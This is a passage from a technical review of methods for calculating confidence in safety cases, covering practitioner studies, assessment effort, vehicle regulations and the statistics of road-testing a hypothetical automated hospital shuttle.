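Suppose a safety case for a shuttle averages the confidence in 20 claims, with the claim about the doors at 80% and the other 19 at 95%. The average is 94.25%. If the door claim were also at 95%, the average would be 95%, so quadrupling the doubt about the doors lowers the result by less than one percentage point. But if these are ordinary confidence figures and the shuttle has to be safe in all 20 respects, confidence in the top claim can't exceed 80%.

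Bloomfield and Rushby see the calculation as a way to find such weak claims, which a yes-or-no verdict would not reveal. A reviewer who looks at all 20 figures can find them this way, but a manager who sees only the figure at the top cannot.

Their defense against the NASA criticism also used to rely on their rules being conservative, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports. *Assurance 2.0*, which used the product rule, called confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. With that rule, the extra doubt about the doors lowers the result from 36% to 30%, a much larger change than with averaging. They no longer recommend the product rule for general use, so their defense now depends mostly on the soundness check.

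The threshold for that check also determines how much the choice of rule matters. The table shows the results for 20 hazard claims that all have to be true and all just reach the threshold:

| Confidence in each claim | Sum of doubts | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 1% | 80% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 80% | 82% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

The rules almost agree when the threshold is 99.9%, but the calculation then adds little to the verdict that every claim is true. At 80% or 95%, the answer depends mostly on which rule the assessors choose.

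### When ordinary doubts look like a known failure

Multiplication has the opposite weakness. Cyra and Górski's method uses a version of it with verbal levels of confidence instead of percentages. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a case with 20 hazards in which the assessors were certain that four were under control, had very high confidence about 13, and had high confidence about three. The result was very low confidence in the system's safety. When they changed the case so that the assessors were certain about 19 hazards but had good evidence that the remaining one was not under control, the result was no confidence.

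They call it implausible that small doubts about each hazard should become a large doubt about the system, though with this many hazards the low figure may be right. Their stronger objection is that the results for the two cases are so similar that a pass mark strict enough to reject the system with the known failure would probably reject the ordinary one too. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend multiplication as an extra check, because a team can use a low product to decide where to look more closely.

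### Where one hazard ends and another begins

Two competent teams could divide the same dangers into different lists of hazards. One might list "hitting a pedestrian" as a single hazard, while the other lists hitting adults, children and wheelchair users separately. The shuttle and the evidence are the same, so confidence in the shuttle's safety should be about the same.

Graydon and Holloway tested this with the 21-hazard example that contains the faulty proof. They merged the first 19 hazards into one and reported that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which would turn an acceptable case into an unacceptable one. But the figure of 0.079 is an arithmetic slip. Only three hazards remain after the merger, and they divided by 21:

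- Printed result: (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.079
- Correct result: (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

The error also affects the uncertainty, which should be 0.075 instead of the printed 0.868. The merged case would still pass by the standard Graydon and Holloway applied to the other versions. So the example doesn't show that relabeling hazards can reverse the decision, although a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is large for a change made only on paper. Their second example, which uses a method by Yamamoto, has no such error. In it, merging nine hazards into one lowered the system's rating from 1.85 to 1.25 on a scale from −2 to 2.

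Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simpler counterexample, in which two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, an average of 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example "contrived" because a good argument divides naturally into parts, and because confidence in the smaller parts would change. For instance, if a team divided one test campaign into ten, each small campaign would give less confidence than the whole.

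For the average to stay at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten parts would have to fall to about 75%. That may happen when a team splits up its evidence, since a tenth of the tests is weaker support for the same claim. But confidence can't fall when a team splits up a hazard, because each narrower claim follows from the broader one. If the shuttle is safe for all pedestrians, for example, it is also safe for children. This part of the reply therefore fails for the kind of example that Graydon and Holloway described.

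The risk weights in Bloomfield and Rushby's method provide a better answer. If the original two subclaims had equal weight, the ten new ones should divide the first one's half between them:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725

When each hazard is weighted by its share of the risk, the result no longer depends on how the team divides up the hazards. But the team has to estimate those shares and adjust them whenever the list changes. Graydon and Holloway found that in every hazard example where the inventors gave weights, the weights were equal, and the papers didn't explain how to choose others. A team that knows little about the relative risks may well use equal weights too, and its result will then depend on how it counts hazards.

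### When the hazard list hardly matters

Another counterexample concerns the sideclaim that the list of hazards is complete. Zhao and colleagues proposed a standard Bayesian network for safety arguments, and in their example 85% confidence in the hazard list led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in the list. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, so changing that confidence has a far larger effect.

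| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Zhao and colleagues' network | Multiplying by the sideclaim |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Graydon and Holloway find it implausible that anyone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would still be 86% confident in the system. The network's three results all fit the formula

confidence in safety = 0.9 × (1 − 0.04 × doubt about the list)

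so even complete distrust of the list can remove only 4% of the confidence. The cause is the probabilities that Zhao and colleagues put into the network, one table of which they themselves called "very arbitrary". Different probabilities would give a different answer. If a gap in the list always made the argument fail, the same network would give 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, exactly as multiplication does. This supports Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to "one size fits all" networks.

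Their own rule has a hidden assumption too. Let c be confidence that the list is complete, and let q be the probability that, if the list has a gap, the missing hazards don't make the system unsafe. Then

confidence in safety = 0.9 × [c + (1 − c) × q]

The network's results correspond to a q of 0.96, which treats a missing hazard as almost always harmless. Multiplication sets q to zero, so any missing hazard counts as serious. The true value probably lies between the two, and neither method estimates it from data. Multiplication is the more cautious method, but its result of 0.09% is better read as a lower limit on the chance that the system is safe than as an estimate of that chance. A team can also set q to zero by rewording the sideclaim as "the list omits no hazard serious enough to make the system unsafe". This claim is more useful, but the team then has to judge how likely it is to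 be true.

One of the twelve methods tries to derive that kind of judgment from a checklist about the hazard log. Its four questions cover how independent the person who checked the log was, whether the team's manager is identified, whether there are attendance records for the workshops, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who everyone knows are hopelessly incompetent, but who work independently and have attended all their training. A long record of incompetence counts as information about competence, so the hazard log can get the highest score. Rewording the competence question would fix this example, but the checklist could still measure the paperwork instead of the search for hazards.

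The scanner example states as background that the team has identified all causes of an overdose, so the calculation leaves out any doubt about that statement. Doubt about the shuttle's list would also be left out if a team recorded the list's completeness as an assumption in GSN and then calculated confidence only from the claims and evidence.

### An error that a sound argument wouldn't prevent

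Bloomfield and Rushby say that their method is not susceptible to any of the counterexamples, and that most of them arise because other methods don't check soundness separately. But some of the errors have nothing to do with soundness. The SERENE project's manual for Bayesian networks includes a pattern for estimating the frequency and severity of failures separately, then combining the two estimates into a measure of safety.

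Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure rates and the same four levels of severity. The most frequent failure is the mildest in the good system but the worst in the bad system, which makes the bad system's total risk about a million times higher. The pattern gives both systems the same score because it does not record which rate belongs to which failure. For the shuttle, it could give frequent scraped bumpers and very rare deaths the same score as frequent deaths and very rare scraped bumpers. The remedy is to multiply each failure's frequency by its severity before adding up the results.

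Bloomfield and Rushby set this method aside because it builds networks without a safety argument like theirs. But they recommend hand-built networks for steps with complicated dependencies, and a team building one could make the same mistake. Checking the argument's logic wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the argument and the network are separate models.

### What still stands

The completeness example doesn't refute multiplication by the sideclaim, and the boundary examples don't refute averages with carefully assigned risk weights. Masking remains a problem wherever assessors average claims that all have to be true. One simple safeguard would be to cap the reported confidence in the top claim at the confidence in its weakest necessary subclaim. In the example with 20 hazards, the manager would then see at most 80% and would at least ask about the doors.

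Two of Graydon and Holloway's more general objections also still apply. They found no trustworthy source for the calculations' inputs, and few of the papers explained how to use the result. If a method gives the shuttle 80%, its operator needs to know whether that is enough to carry passengers. Bloomfield and Rushby don't set a minimum score either, but the comparisons they recommend need less accuracy.

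Researchers have kept proposing methods since 2016 but have tested them unevenly. Bloomfield and Rushby worked through several of the NASA counterexamples by hand. Diemert and Weber compared three methods by the number of decisions and the effort they require, not by the accuracy of their results. Herd and colleagues tried their subjective-logic method on one small argument with three sets of evidence. They also lowered confidence in an assumption and confirmed that confidence in the top claim fell. This resembles the completeness test, but they didn't test for masking or sensitivity to hazard boundaries.

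Their method passes part of the masking test. It multiplies opinions about claims that all have to be true, so one uncontrolled hazard would pull down the result. But it combines independent sources about the same claim using the same kind of fusion as the scanner example. In that example, a proof gives 0.95 belief that the software is correct and a failed test gives 0.95 disbelief, so the combined opinion is 0.49 belief and 0.49 disbelief. Adding a code inspection that finds no problem, with 0.60 belief and 0.40 uncertainty, changes the result to 0.51 belief and 0.47 disbelief.

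The formula works as intended for independent opinions, but an engineer would want to know why the test failed. Graydon and Holloway suggest that someone might have set an option wrongly in the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Neither the proof nor the inspection would necessarily reveal this, because both apply to the source code. Finding the cause would be more useful than any calculation that combines the three results.

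### How to test a method properly

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests that would provide better evidence than worked examples.

- **Repeatability.** Representative assessors who apply the method to the same argument should get similar results.
- **Insensitivity to harmless variation.** Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also lead to similar results.
- **Predictive power.** Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents.

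To test repeatability, researchers could give the shuttle's safety case to several independent groups of assessors. If one group arrives at 60% and another at 95%, the number depends too much on who calculates it. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the number is right because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reports "medium confidence" is perfectly repeatable.

Researchers could test for harmless variation by having several teams write their own safety cases for the same shuttle. Some teams would organize the argument by hazard and others by component, and they would draw the boundaries between hazards differently. Independent reviewers would have to decide which arguments were acceptable before anyone saw the calculated results, because otherwise the researchers could blame any awkward result on a bad argument. The method that always reports "medium confidence" would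 also pass this test.

Predictive power is the test that this useless method would fail, but it is also the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Researchers would need a large collection of old safety cases, with confidence figures that nobody had adjusted after learning what happened. Even a clear link between higher confidence and fewer accidents would show only that the method ranks systems in a useful order. To show that a 95% confidence figure is accurate, researchers would have to find that about five in every hundred top claims with that figure were false.

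## What studies of practitioners show about judgment, acceptance and cost

Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve confidence methods, and papers on five of them suggest that the methods will help analysts judge a safety case more accurately than they could unaided. Recalculating examples can't test that, because people supply the inputs. The review found only two studies of people: an experiment with students and a survey of experts.

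### Whether people give consistent answers

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ran the experiment. Their method asks an assessor two questions about each premise. One is whether the evidence favors accepting it, with four possible answers: acceptable, tolerable, opposable and rejectable. The other is how sure the assessor is, on six levels from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". If the levels are evenly spaced, "with high confidence tolerable" means a confidence of 0.6 and a decision value of 2/3, which gives

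belief = 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, disbelief = 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, uncertainty = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

Cyra and Górski had no evidence that even spacing was right, so they used the experiment to find a better spacing and to see how well the method matched human judgment. They recruited 31 master's students in information technology who had attended a two-hour lecture on arguments of this kind. The researchers gave each student five small arguments, with ten different sets of ratings for the parts of each, and the student rated the conclusion for every set. Each student later repeated ten of their 50 ratings.

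| How the conclusion gets its support | Students analyzed | Scale | Difference between a student's first and repeated rating | Difference between the student and the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments for the same claim | 8 | Confidence | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| | | Decision | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Premises that each cover part of the claim | 10 | Confidence | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| | | Decision | 0.62 | 0.78 |
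| Premises that must all be true | 6 | Confidence | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| | | Decision | 0.87 | 0.66 |

A difference of 1 means one level apart. The figures are root-mean-square values, which give extra weight to large differences. A student would score 1 by changing every answer by one level, or by repeating three out of four answers and changing the other by two levels.

Cyra and Górski are too generous in concluding that the method did as well as the data allowed. They base this on its error being about as large as the difference between students' repeated ratings. When a student rates the same thing twice, both ratings contain some random variation, so they typically differ from each other by more than either differs from the student's average view. If the variation in the two ratings is independent, a method that predicted every student's average perfectly would miss single ratings by the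 repeat difference divided by √2. For confidence in independent arguments, that is 1.03/√2, or about 0.73, but the method's error was 1.06. The method came close to this limit in only one of the six comparisons, the decision scale for premises that must all be true (0.66 against a limit of 0.62). The published figures don't show how much of the remaining error comes from the method and how much from students disagreeing with each other.

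Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but object that Cyra and Górski used the same answers to adjust the method and to assess it. Each rule had only six adjustable constants, fitted to at least 300 ratings, so reusing the answers probably inflated the results less than the narrow choice of people and arguments did. Experienced assessors might judge differently from students, and five small arguments of each type may not resemble those in a real safety case. Cyra and Górski also dropped seven of the 31 students, one for cheating, others for leaving answers out, and some for giving ratings that seemed unreasonable. Dropping people for unreasonable ratings makes the rest look more consistent.

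A deeper problem is that the experiment measured the method's accuracy against unaided human judgment, although an earlier paper had justified the method by arguing that people reason poorly from uncertain sources. The method's supporters could reply that people judge small steps well but have trouble following a long chain of them, so a method that imitates people on each step and combines the results arithmetically might do better than people on a whole case. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the students judged only single steps.

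Inconsistency of this size can matter a great deal once the arithmetic starts. Suppose an assessor accepts each of the hospital shuttle's three hazard claims "with very high confidence", which is 0.8 on the evenly spaced scale. If all three must be true and the reasoning itself is certain, the method multiplies them:

- All three at 0.8 give 0.51, which is closest to "high confidence".
- One claim a level lower gives 0.38, or "low confidence".
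- All three a level lower give 0.22, or "very low confidence".

An assessor who felt more cautious a week later could therefore lower the top claim from "high" to "very low" without learning anything new about the shuttle.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey about a different method, the one with the checklist about the hazard log. The method was designed to capture secondary reasons for trusting evidence, such as the tools used to produce it and the experience of the person who produced it. Twenty-one safety experts saw a presentation about the method and were then asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

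Graydon and Holloway point out that people who have just watched a presentation may give the answer they think the researchers want, and that the published papers describe no precautions against this. The experts also had no results to judge by, so their answers show only that the method sounded sensible to 13 of them. Testing whether it makes assessments more accurate would require an experiment in which the right answers are known.

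Neither study measured whether two qualified assessors give the same shuttle similar numbers, which is what a regulator would most want to know. Later research hasn't measured this for Certus, the method that uses nine verbal levels of belief. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, evaluates how Certus carries belief up an argument, how sensitive it is to changes, what kinds of reasoning it can express and how much work it takes, and applies it to a case study of a ventilator. The evaluation doesn't cover agreement between assessors. Verbal levels don't ensure agreement by themselves, since Cyra and Górski's students were choosing from verbal levels too.

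Reviewers who avoid numbers can also be inconsistent, as the two who found the 45 flaws were. A fair experiment would give the same cases to one group using a confidence method and another using ordinary review, then compare how much the members of each group disagreed with one another.

### What practitioners use, and why

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The most common ways of assessing confidence were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters, and comparing the case with a checklist. Participants preferred qualitative methods like these, and 13 of the 19 viewed quantitative ones negatively.

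The practitioners' reasons were mostly practical. The methods take extra work, and there is too little guidance on applying them. The inputs are subjective, the results are hard to interpret, and people don't know whether they can trust the methods. The practitioners' experience on the job led them to objections close to those Graydon and Holloway reached by recalculating examples.

Some of the objections apply equally to the alternatives, since a colleague's approval is subjective and a checklist can be hard to interpret. The difference may be that the shuttle team can act on a reviewer's comment such as "I don't believe the door trials covered winter coats", whereas someone would have to trace a confidence of 0.76 back to its inputs to learn anything about coats.

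Diemert's thesis derives requirements for a better method from the interviews. The method should work with structured arguments and defeaters, reduce subjectivity, give results that people can interpret, and have mechanics they can understand. It should also let users express nuanced reasoning, come with advice on when to use it and when to stop, and take as little effort as reasonably practicable. Certus is Diemert's attempt to meet these requirements. Some of them can conflict, because a method that lets users express more nuanced reasoning usually gives them more to decide.

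Nineteen interviews can identify practitioners' concerns, but they are too few to estimate how common each opinion is across the profession. They also can't show that quantitative methods fail or give worse answers. The unfavorable opinions of 13 practitioners are no more proof of that than the favorable opinions of 13 experts are proof that Nair and colleagues' method works. The practitioners' opinions do make it unlikely that the profession will adopt a method voluntarily until somebody has tested it.

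A second set of interviews suggests that a minority of practitioners already use numbers. *The many faces of safety cases* (Stålhane and Myklebust, 2023) reports group interviews with 35 experts at 17 companies and organizations, most of them Norwegian or Swedish. (Myklebust gave the totals as 36 experts from 18 companies in a talk that Correa-Jullian and colleagues summarize.) The study is part of a Norwegian project that aims to run a regular passenger service using driverless buses with no operator on board. None of the companies developed AI systems, so their experience comes from more conventional technology than the shuttle's pedestrian detector.

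Three of the 17 companies had begun to require a probability for every claim and argument, in answer to "how strongly do we believe this?" Stålhane and Myklebust suggest combining these probabilities with Dempster-Shafer theory. They say this mixes safety with trust, because they think a safety case rests on evidence and trust rests on belief. That distinction is too sharp, since someone still has to judge what the evidence shows, but it may explain why engineers who are comfortable with failure rates are uneasy about stating a degree of belief.

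Most of the companies had other purposes in mind:

| What the companies said | Companies, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Safety cases help people communicate | 13 |
| Work on the safety case should start as early as possible | 13 |
| The purpose is to show that they followed the relevant standards and regulations | 10 |
| They keep records linking the product to the safety case | 8 |
| Writing a good safety case takes a lot of time | 5 |
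| They develop the safety case continuously alongside the product | 3 |

These counts come from open discussion, so a company that didn't mention something might still have agreed with it if asked. The five that complained about time are therefore a minimum. One company went further and said a safety case proves nothing, because it only describes how the developers worked.

A calculated confidence figure has little use in a safety case written mainly to demonstrate compliance. Stålhane and Myklebust compare the author of such a case to the supplier's lawyer, and a lawyer gains nothing by disclosing doubt about the client's innocence. Confidence figures are more useful to a team that is still deciding what to fix, which is the use Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. That team needs a safety case while the design can still change, but only three companies worked on theirs continuously.

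Poor records of how the safety case relates to the product would make any confidence figure unreliable. If the shuttle's team retrains the pedestrian detector without knowing which claims depended on the old one, the figure still applies to the vehicle as it was before the retraining. Nine of the 17 companies did not report keeping the records that would prevent this.

Stålhane and Myklebust also warn that companies analyze safety differently, find different dangerous events and so write different safety cases, which may lead to different decisions about what is acceptable. A related problem is that a claim can be divided into subclaims in several ways, and nobody they interviewed had a solution. Graydon and Holloway's tests with merged hazards show that the choice of division can change a calculated result.

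An earlier study, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), drew on in-depth interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts. They too valued safety cases for communication. Their main difficulties were weak software tools, poor integration with the rest of development and a shortage of experienced people. That shortage is a problem for quantitative methods, which need experienced people to supply the inputs.

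### What the calculation costs

Practitioners named extra work as a barrier, and Diemert and Weber have tried to estimate how much there would be. Their model counts the decisions a method requires and multiplies them by the time each one takes:

T = t₁ × C × [αp + (1 − α)p′] + t₂ × E × [αv + (1 − α)v′]

T is the total time, C is the number of claims, and E is the number of pieces of evidence. An argument step needs p decisions if the user sets everything by hand and p′ if the software supplies sensible defaults. The corresponding numbers for a piece of evidence are v and v′. The share that needs full treatment is α. Each decision takes t₁ minutes for an argument step and t₂ minutes for a piece of evidence.

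Diemert and Weber chose a realistic argument size by averaging six published arguments, including one about protecting the Large Hadron Collider from damage and one about a medical ventilator. They model the argument as a regular tree ten levels high, in which each claim has an average of 1.72 subclaims. The tree has 226 claims and 132 pieces of evidence. They set α at 0.2 because about a fifth of the argument steps in earlier analyses had needed custom treatment.

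For the Bayesian method of Hobbs and Lloyd, a step done by hand takes 3.72 decisions: one weight for each subclaim, the choice between "noisy AND" and "noisy OR", and the leakage. With defaults it takes one, and so does each piece of evidence. Diemert and Weber allow half a minute for a decision about a step and five minutes for one about evidence, so

T = 0.5 × 226 × (0.2 × 3.72 + 0.8 × 1) + 5 × 132 × 1 ≈ 174 + 660 = 834 minutes

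which is about 14 hours. The same calculation gives 13 hours for Certus and 26 for a Dempster-Shafer method.

Nearly 80% of the Bayesian total is the five minutes for each piece of evidence, and Diemert and Weber say that they chose their timings by intuition. Some evidence takes seconds to judge, such as whether a manager approved a document. A report on the shuttle's winter trials could take a morning. The formula gives very different totals as that one assumption changes:

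| Minutes per evidence decision | Certus | Bayesian method | Dempster-Shafer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| 5 (Diemert and Weber's assumption) | 13 hours | 14 hours | 26 hours |
| 30 | 68 hours | 69 hours | 136 hours |

The ranking is no more reliable than the totals. The Dempster-Shafer method appears to take twice as long because it requires two judgments about each piece of evidence, whether to accept it and how confidently, and the model allots five minutes to each. But an assessor who has read a report to make one judgment doesn't have to reread it to make the other. If the two judgments together took five minutes, the total would fall from 26 hours to 15. The gap between Certus and the Bayesian method is only about 45 minutes, and it depends entirely on assumptions about defaults. Certus is Diemert and Weber's own method, and Diemert discloses working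 for a company that sells software for managing assurance cases.

Defaults save time, but they can also change the answer. In the model, the software for the Bayesian method divides influence equally among the subclaims, so each of three subclaims gets a weight of one third. With no leakage, the shuttle's three hazard claims, at 90%, 85% and 80%, then give

(1 − 0.10/3) × (1 − 0.15/3) × (1 − 0.20/3) ≈ 0.857

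That is above the 0.612 that full weights give, and above 0.80, the upper limit for claims that must all be true. Under the model's assumptions, a team that accepted the default would spend 14 hours on the whole case instead of the 18 needed to set every step by hand, but its figure for the top claim would be impossibly high.

Even the larger totals are small compared with the 20 person-years that the seL4 proof took. Sixty-nine hours is less than two working weeks, and some of that time isn't extra, because a competent reviewer has to read the evidence whether or not they assign a number. A panel of five assessors who spent half an hour together on each item would need about 345 hours between them, more than eight weeks of one person's time, and they would have to repeat some of the work after every significant update to the shuttle.

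The time required is probably a barrier mostly when combined with doubt about the methods. A company might well spend two weeks on a result it could rely on, but few managers will spend that long on a figure that the next assessor might not reproduce. The real times would be easy to measure if a few teams timed themselves applying each method to a finished case, and the same exercise would show how far their answers agreed.

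### What standards and regulators ask for

In interviews with Diemert, Shortt and Weber, practitioners complained that standards require an assurance case without explaining how to assess confidence in it. A British defense standard quoted by Correa-Jullian and colleagues supports the complaint. It calls for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use. "Valid" might suggest a logical proof, but the case must also convince a reader, and the definition doesn't specify how convinced the reader has to be.

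UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is the most detailed attempt to apply the method to products like the shuttle. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and it gives developers long lists of hazards and mistakes to consider. Those lists help with completeness. For example, a prompt about passengers getting on and off may lead a team to consider coats caught in doors, which it would otherwise have missed. The standard lets developers choose their own engineering methods and doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Developers may include formal proof or a confidence calculation in their case, but the standard doesn't require either.

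Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes roads safer. This partly answers the question the Southampton workshop left open about what "acceptably" should mean. The Act doesn't say how sure the authorities must be that a particular vehicle meets the standard, so an official could conclude that it does whether they were 60% or 99% sure.

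United Nations rules, which many countries use to approve new vehicles, rely on the idea of unreasonable risk. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help. The manufacturer has to show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks, and the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the car. Guidance in the regulation models how a skilled driver would react when another car cuts in, to work out which crashes the system should be able to prevent. This calculation, like the RSS rules, is about driving and doesn't measure how far to believe the safety analysis. The UN text drafted for automated driving systems in general goes further by requiring a safety case, along with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

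None of these rules requires a proof that the vehicle is safe or a stated level of confidence in the top claim, which helps to explain why so few companies calculate their confidence. Ten of the 17 companies that Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed wrote safety cases to show compliance. A number that no rule requires doesn't help them do that, and it could give an assessor something else to question.

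Regulators also have a good reason not to require a numerical confidence level yet. If a rule required at least 95% confidence in the top claim, a developer could pass by choosing a formula that gives a high enough figure, because the available formulas give anything from 55% to 99.7% for the same three judgments about the shuttle. The rule would have to specify the formula, how to divide up hazards and how to train assessors, and no one has shown that any such combination gives accurate results. A regulator could more safely ask developers to list their weakest claims and explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable, which needs no formula.

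Comparing the shuttle with human drivers requires a number, but that number is an accident rate, not a degree of belief. The operator would have to show how often the shuttle injures people and how often careful drivers would do so on the same loop. A single shuttle on a hospital campus may need many years to cover enough miles for this comparison.

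## What operating records can show statistically

A developer can also test its vehicles by driving them and counting the crashes. Correa-Jullian and colleagues ask whether a billion miles of test driving would be efficient, necessary or sufficient for showing that a highly automated vehicle is safe. The answer depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

### The miles a clean record needs

Suppose a fleet has an average of r deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same risk regardless of what happened on the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

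(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A common standard of proof is a test that an unsafe fleet would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, applied this to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013:

n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

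A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance without a fatal crash. Showing that more common harms are rare enough takes far less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to support a claim of matching that rate. Supporting the claim that the hospital shuttle injures fewer than one pedestrian per million miles would take 3 million miles without such an injury, which is 82 years of driving for one shuttle at 100 miles a day.

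A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to record (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths before its rate could be estimated to within 20%. At the human rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

The 95% in this calculation describes the test, not a degree of belief that the fleet is safe. A degree of belief requires a prior, which states how plausible each possible fatality rate was before the driving began. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show that 95% belief also requires 275 million miles under a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 per mile as equally plausible. But that prior gives a 50% chance that the car kills someone at least once every two miles on average. Nobody would road-test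 a car they thought was that likely to kill, so the prior doesn't describe what anyone believes.

### The rarest failures

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used the same arithmetic to give an earlier, more general warning about software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for equipment on passenger aircraft. That requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of a thousand aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

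If an observer starts with no useful prior belief and sees the software run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A period of operation without failure supports only an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length. A year without failure, for example, supports an even chance of a second. Supporting an even chance of a billion failure-free hours takes a billion failure-free hours of operation first, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli of NASA also concluded that statistical methods can't feasibly quantify the reliability of life-critical software.

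Finding and fixing faults takes longer as software improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units between those two failures, so almost twelve times as much testing less than quadrupled the estimated time to the next failure.

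Other evidence can reduce the testing needed, but its own record is usually short. Suppose a development method has produced n products and all of them met their reliability target. Starting from ignorance about the method, the probability that the next product will also meet its target is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If eight out of eight earlier products met the target, that gives 90% confidence that a new one will. This holds only if the new product is similar to the earlier ones and somebody has established that those met the target, which is the same problem as establishing it for the new one.

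The limit on what testing can establish depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing is practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed numerical limit, though people often cite them for one. A shuttle that has to avoid minor injuries may be well within the limit, while a flight-control computer may be far beyond it.

### Adding what engineers already believe

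Conservative Bayesian inference combines a clean driving record with the engineers' earlier confidence in the system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was an early attempt to derive cautious conclusions from an expert's limited statement about a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues extended the approach to driverless cars. Their assessor needs to state only part of a prior belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most one per billion miles." Of all the priors that fit that statement, the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

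Let the target be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The least favorable prior for a clean record has two parts:

- The 90% all goes to a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹, the highest rate the statement allows. Any lower rate would make a clean record more likely and so raise confidence.
- The other 10% goes to a rate just above the target. If it were below the target, the car would be safe enough, and if it were much higher, clean miles would quickly rule it out.

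Now let the fleet drive 100 million miles without a death. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ the chance of this is e^(−0.1), or 0.905. At the target rate it is e^(−1.09), or 0.336. By Bayes' rule,

confidence = (0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.336) ≈ 0.96

The clean driving record raised the engineers' confidence in the rate from 90% to 96%. If they had started at 10%, the same record would have raised it to only 23%.

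Zhao and colleagues give an example with a stricter engineering goal, that the car be a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million lies between the two, so ignoring prior evidence can require too many miles or too few.

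The 90% needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that stops the car if the learned driver makes a dangerous choice. They would also count simulation and the record of similar systems as evidence. The RSS proofs could contribute, to the extent that their assumptions hold on real roads.

The least favorable prior also depends on the question. Suppose the fleet has driven only 10 million clean miles, and the assessor wants the expected death rate instead of confidence in the target. The two-part prior above gives 1.9 deaths per billion miles. A prior that moves the doubtful 10% to a rate of 10⁻⁷ per mile also fits the assessor's statement, but gives 4.9. An assessor who reuses the first prior because it was conservative for the earlier question could therefore understate the expected death rate by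 more than half.

### After one death

Suppose instead that one person dies during the 100 million miles. Each term in the calculation now also includes the death rate itself, because a death is more likely if the rate is higher. With the 90% still at 10⁻⁹, confidence falls to

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.905) / (0.9 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.905 + 0.1 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × 0.336) ≈ 0.69

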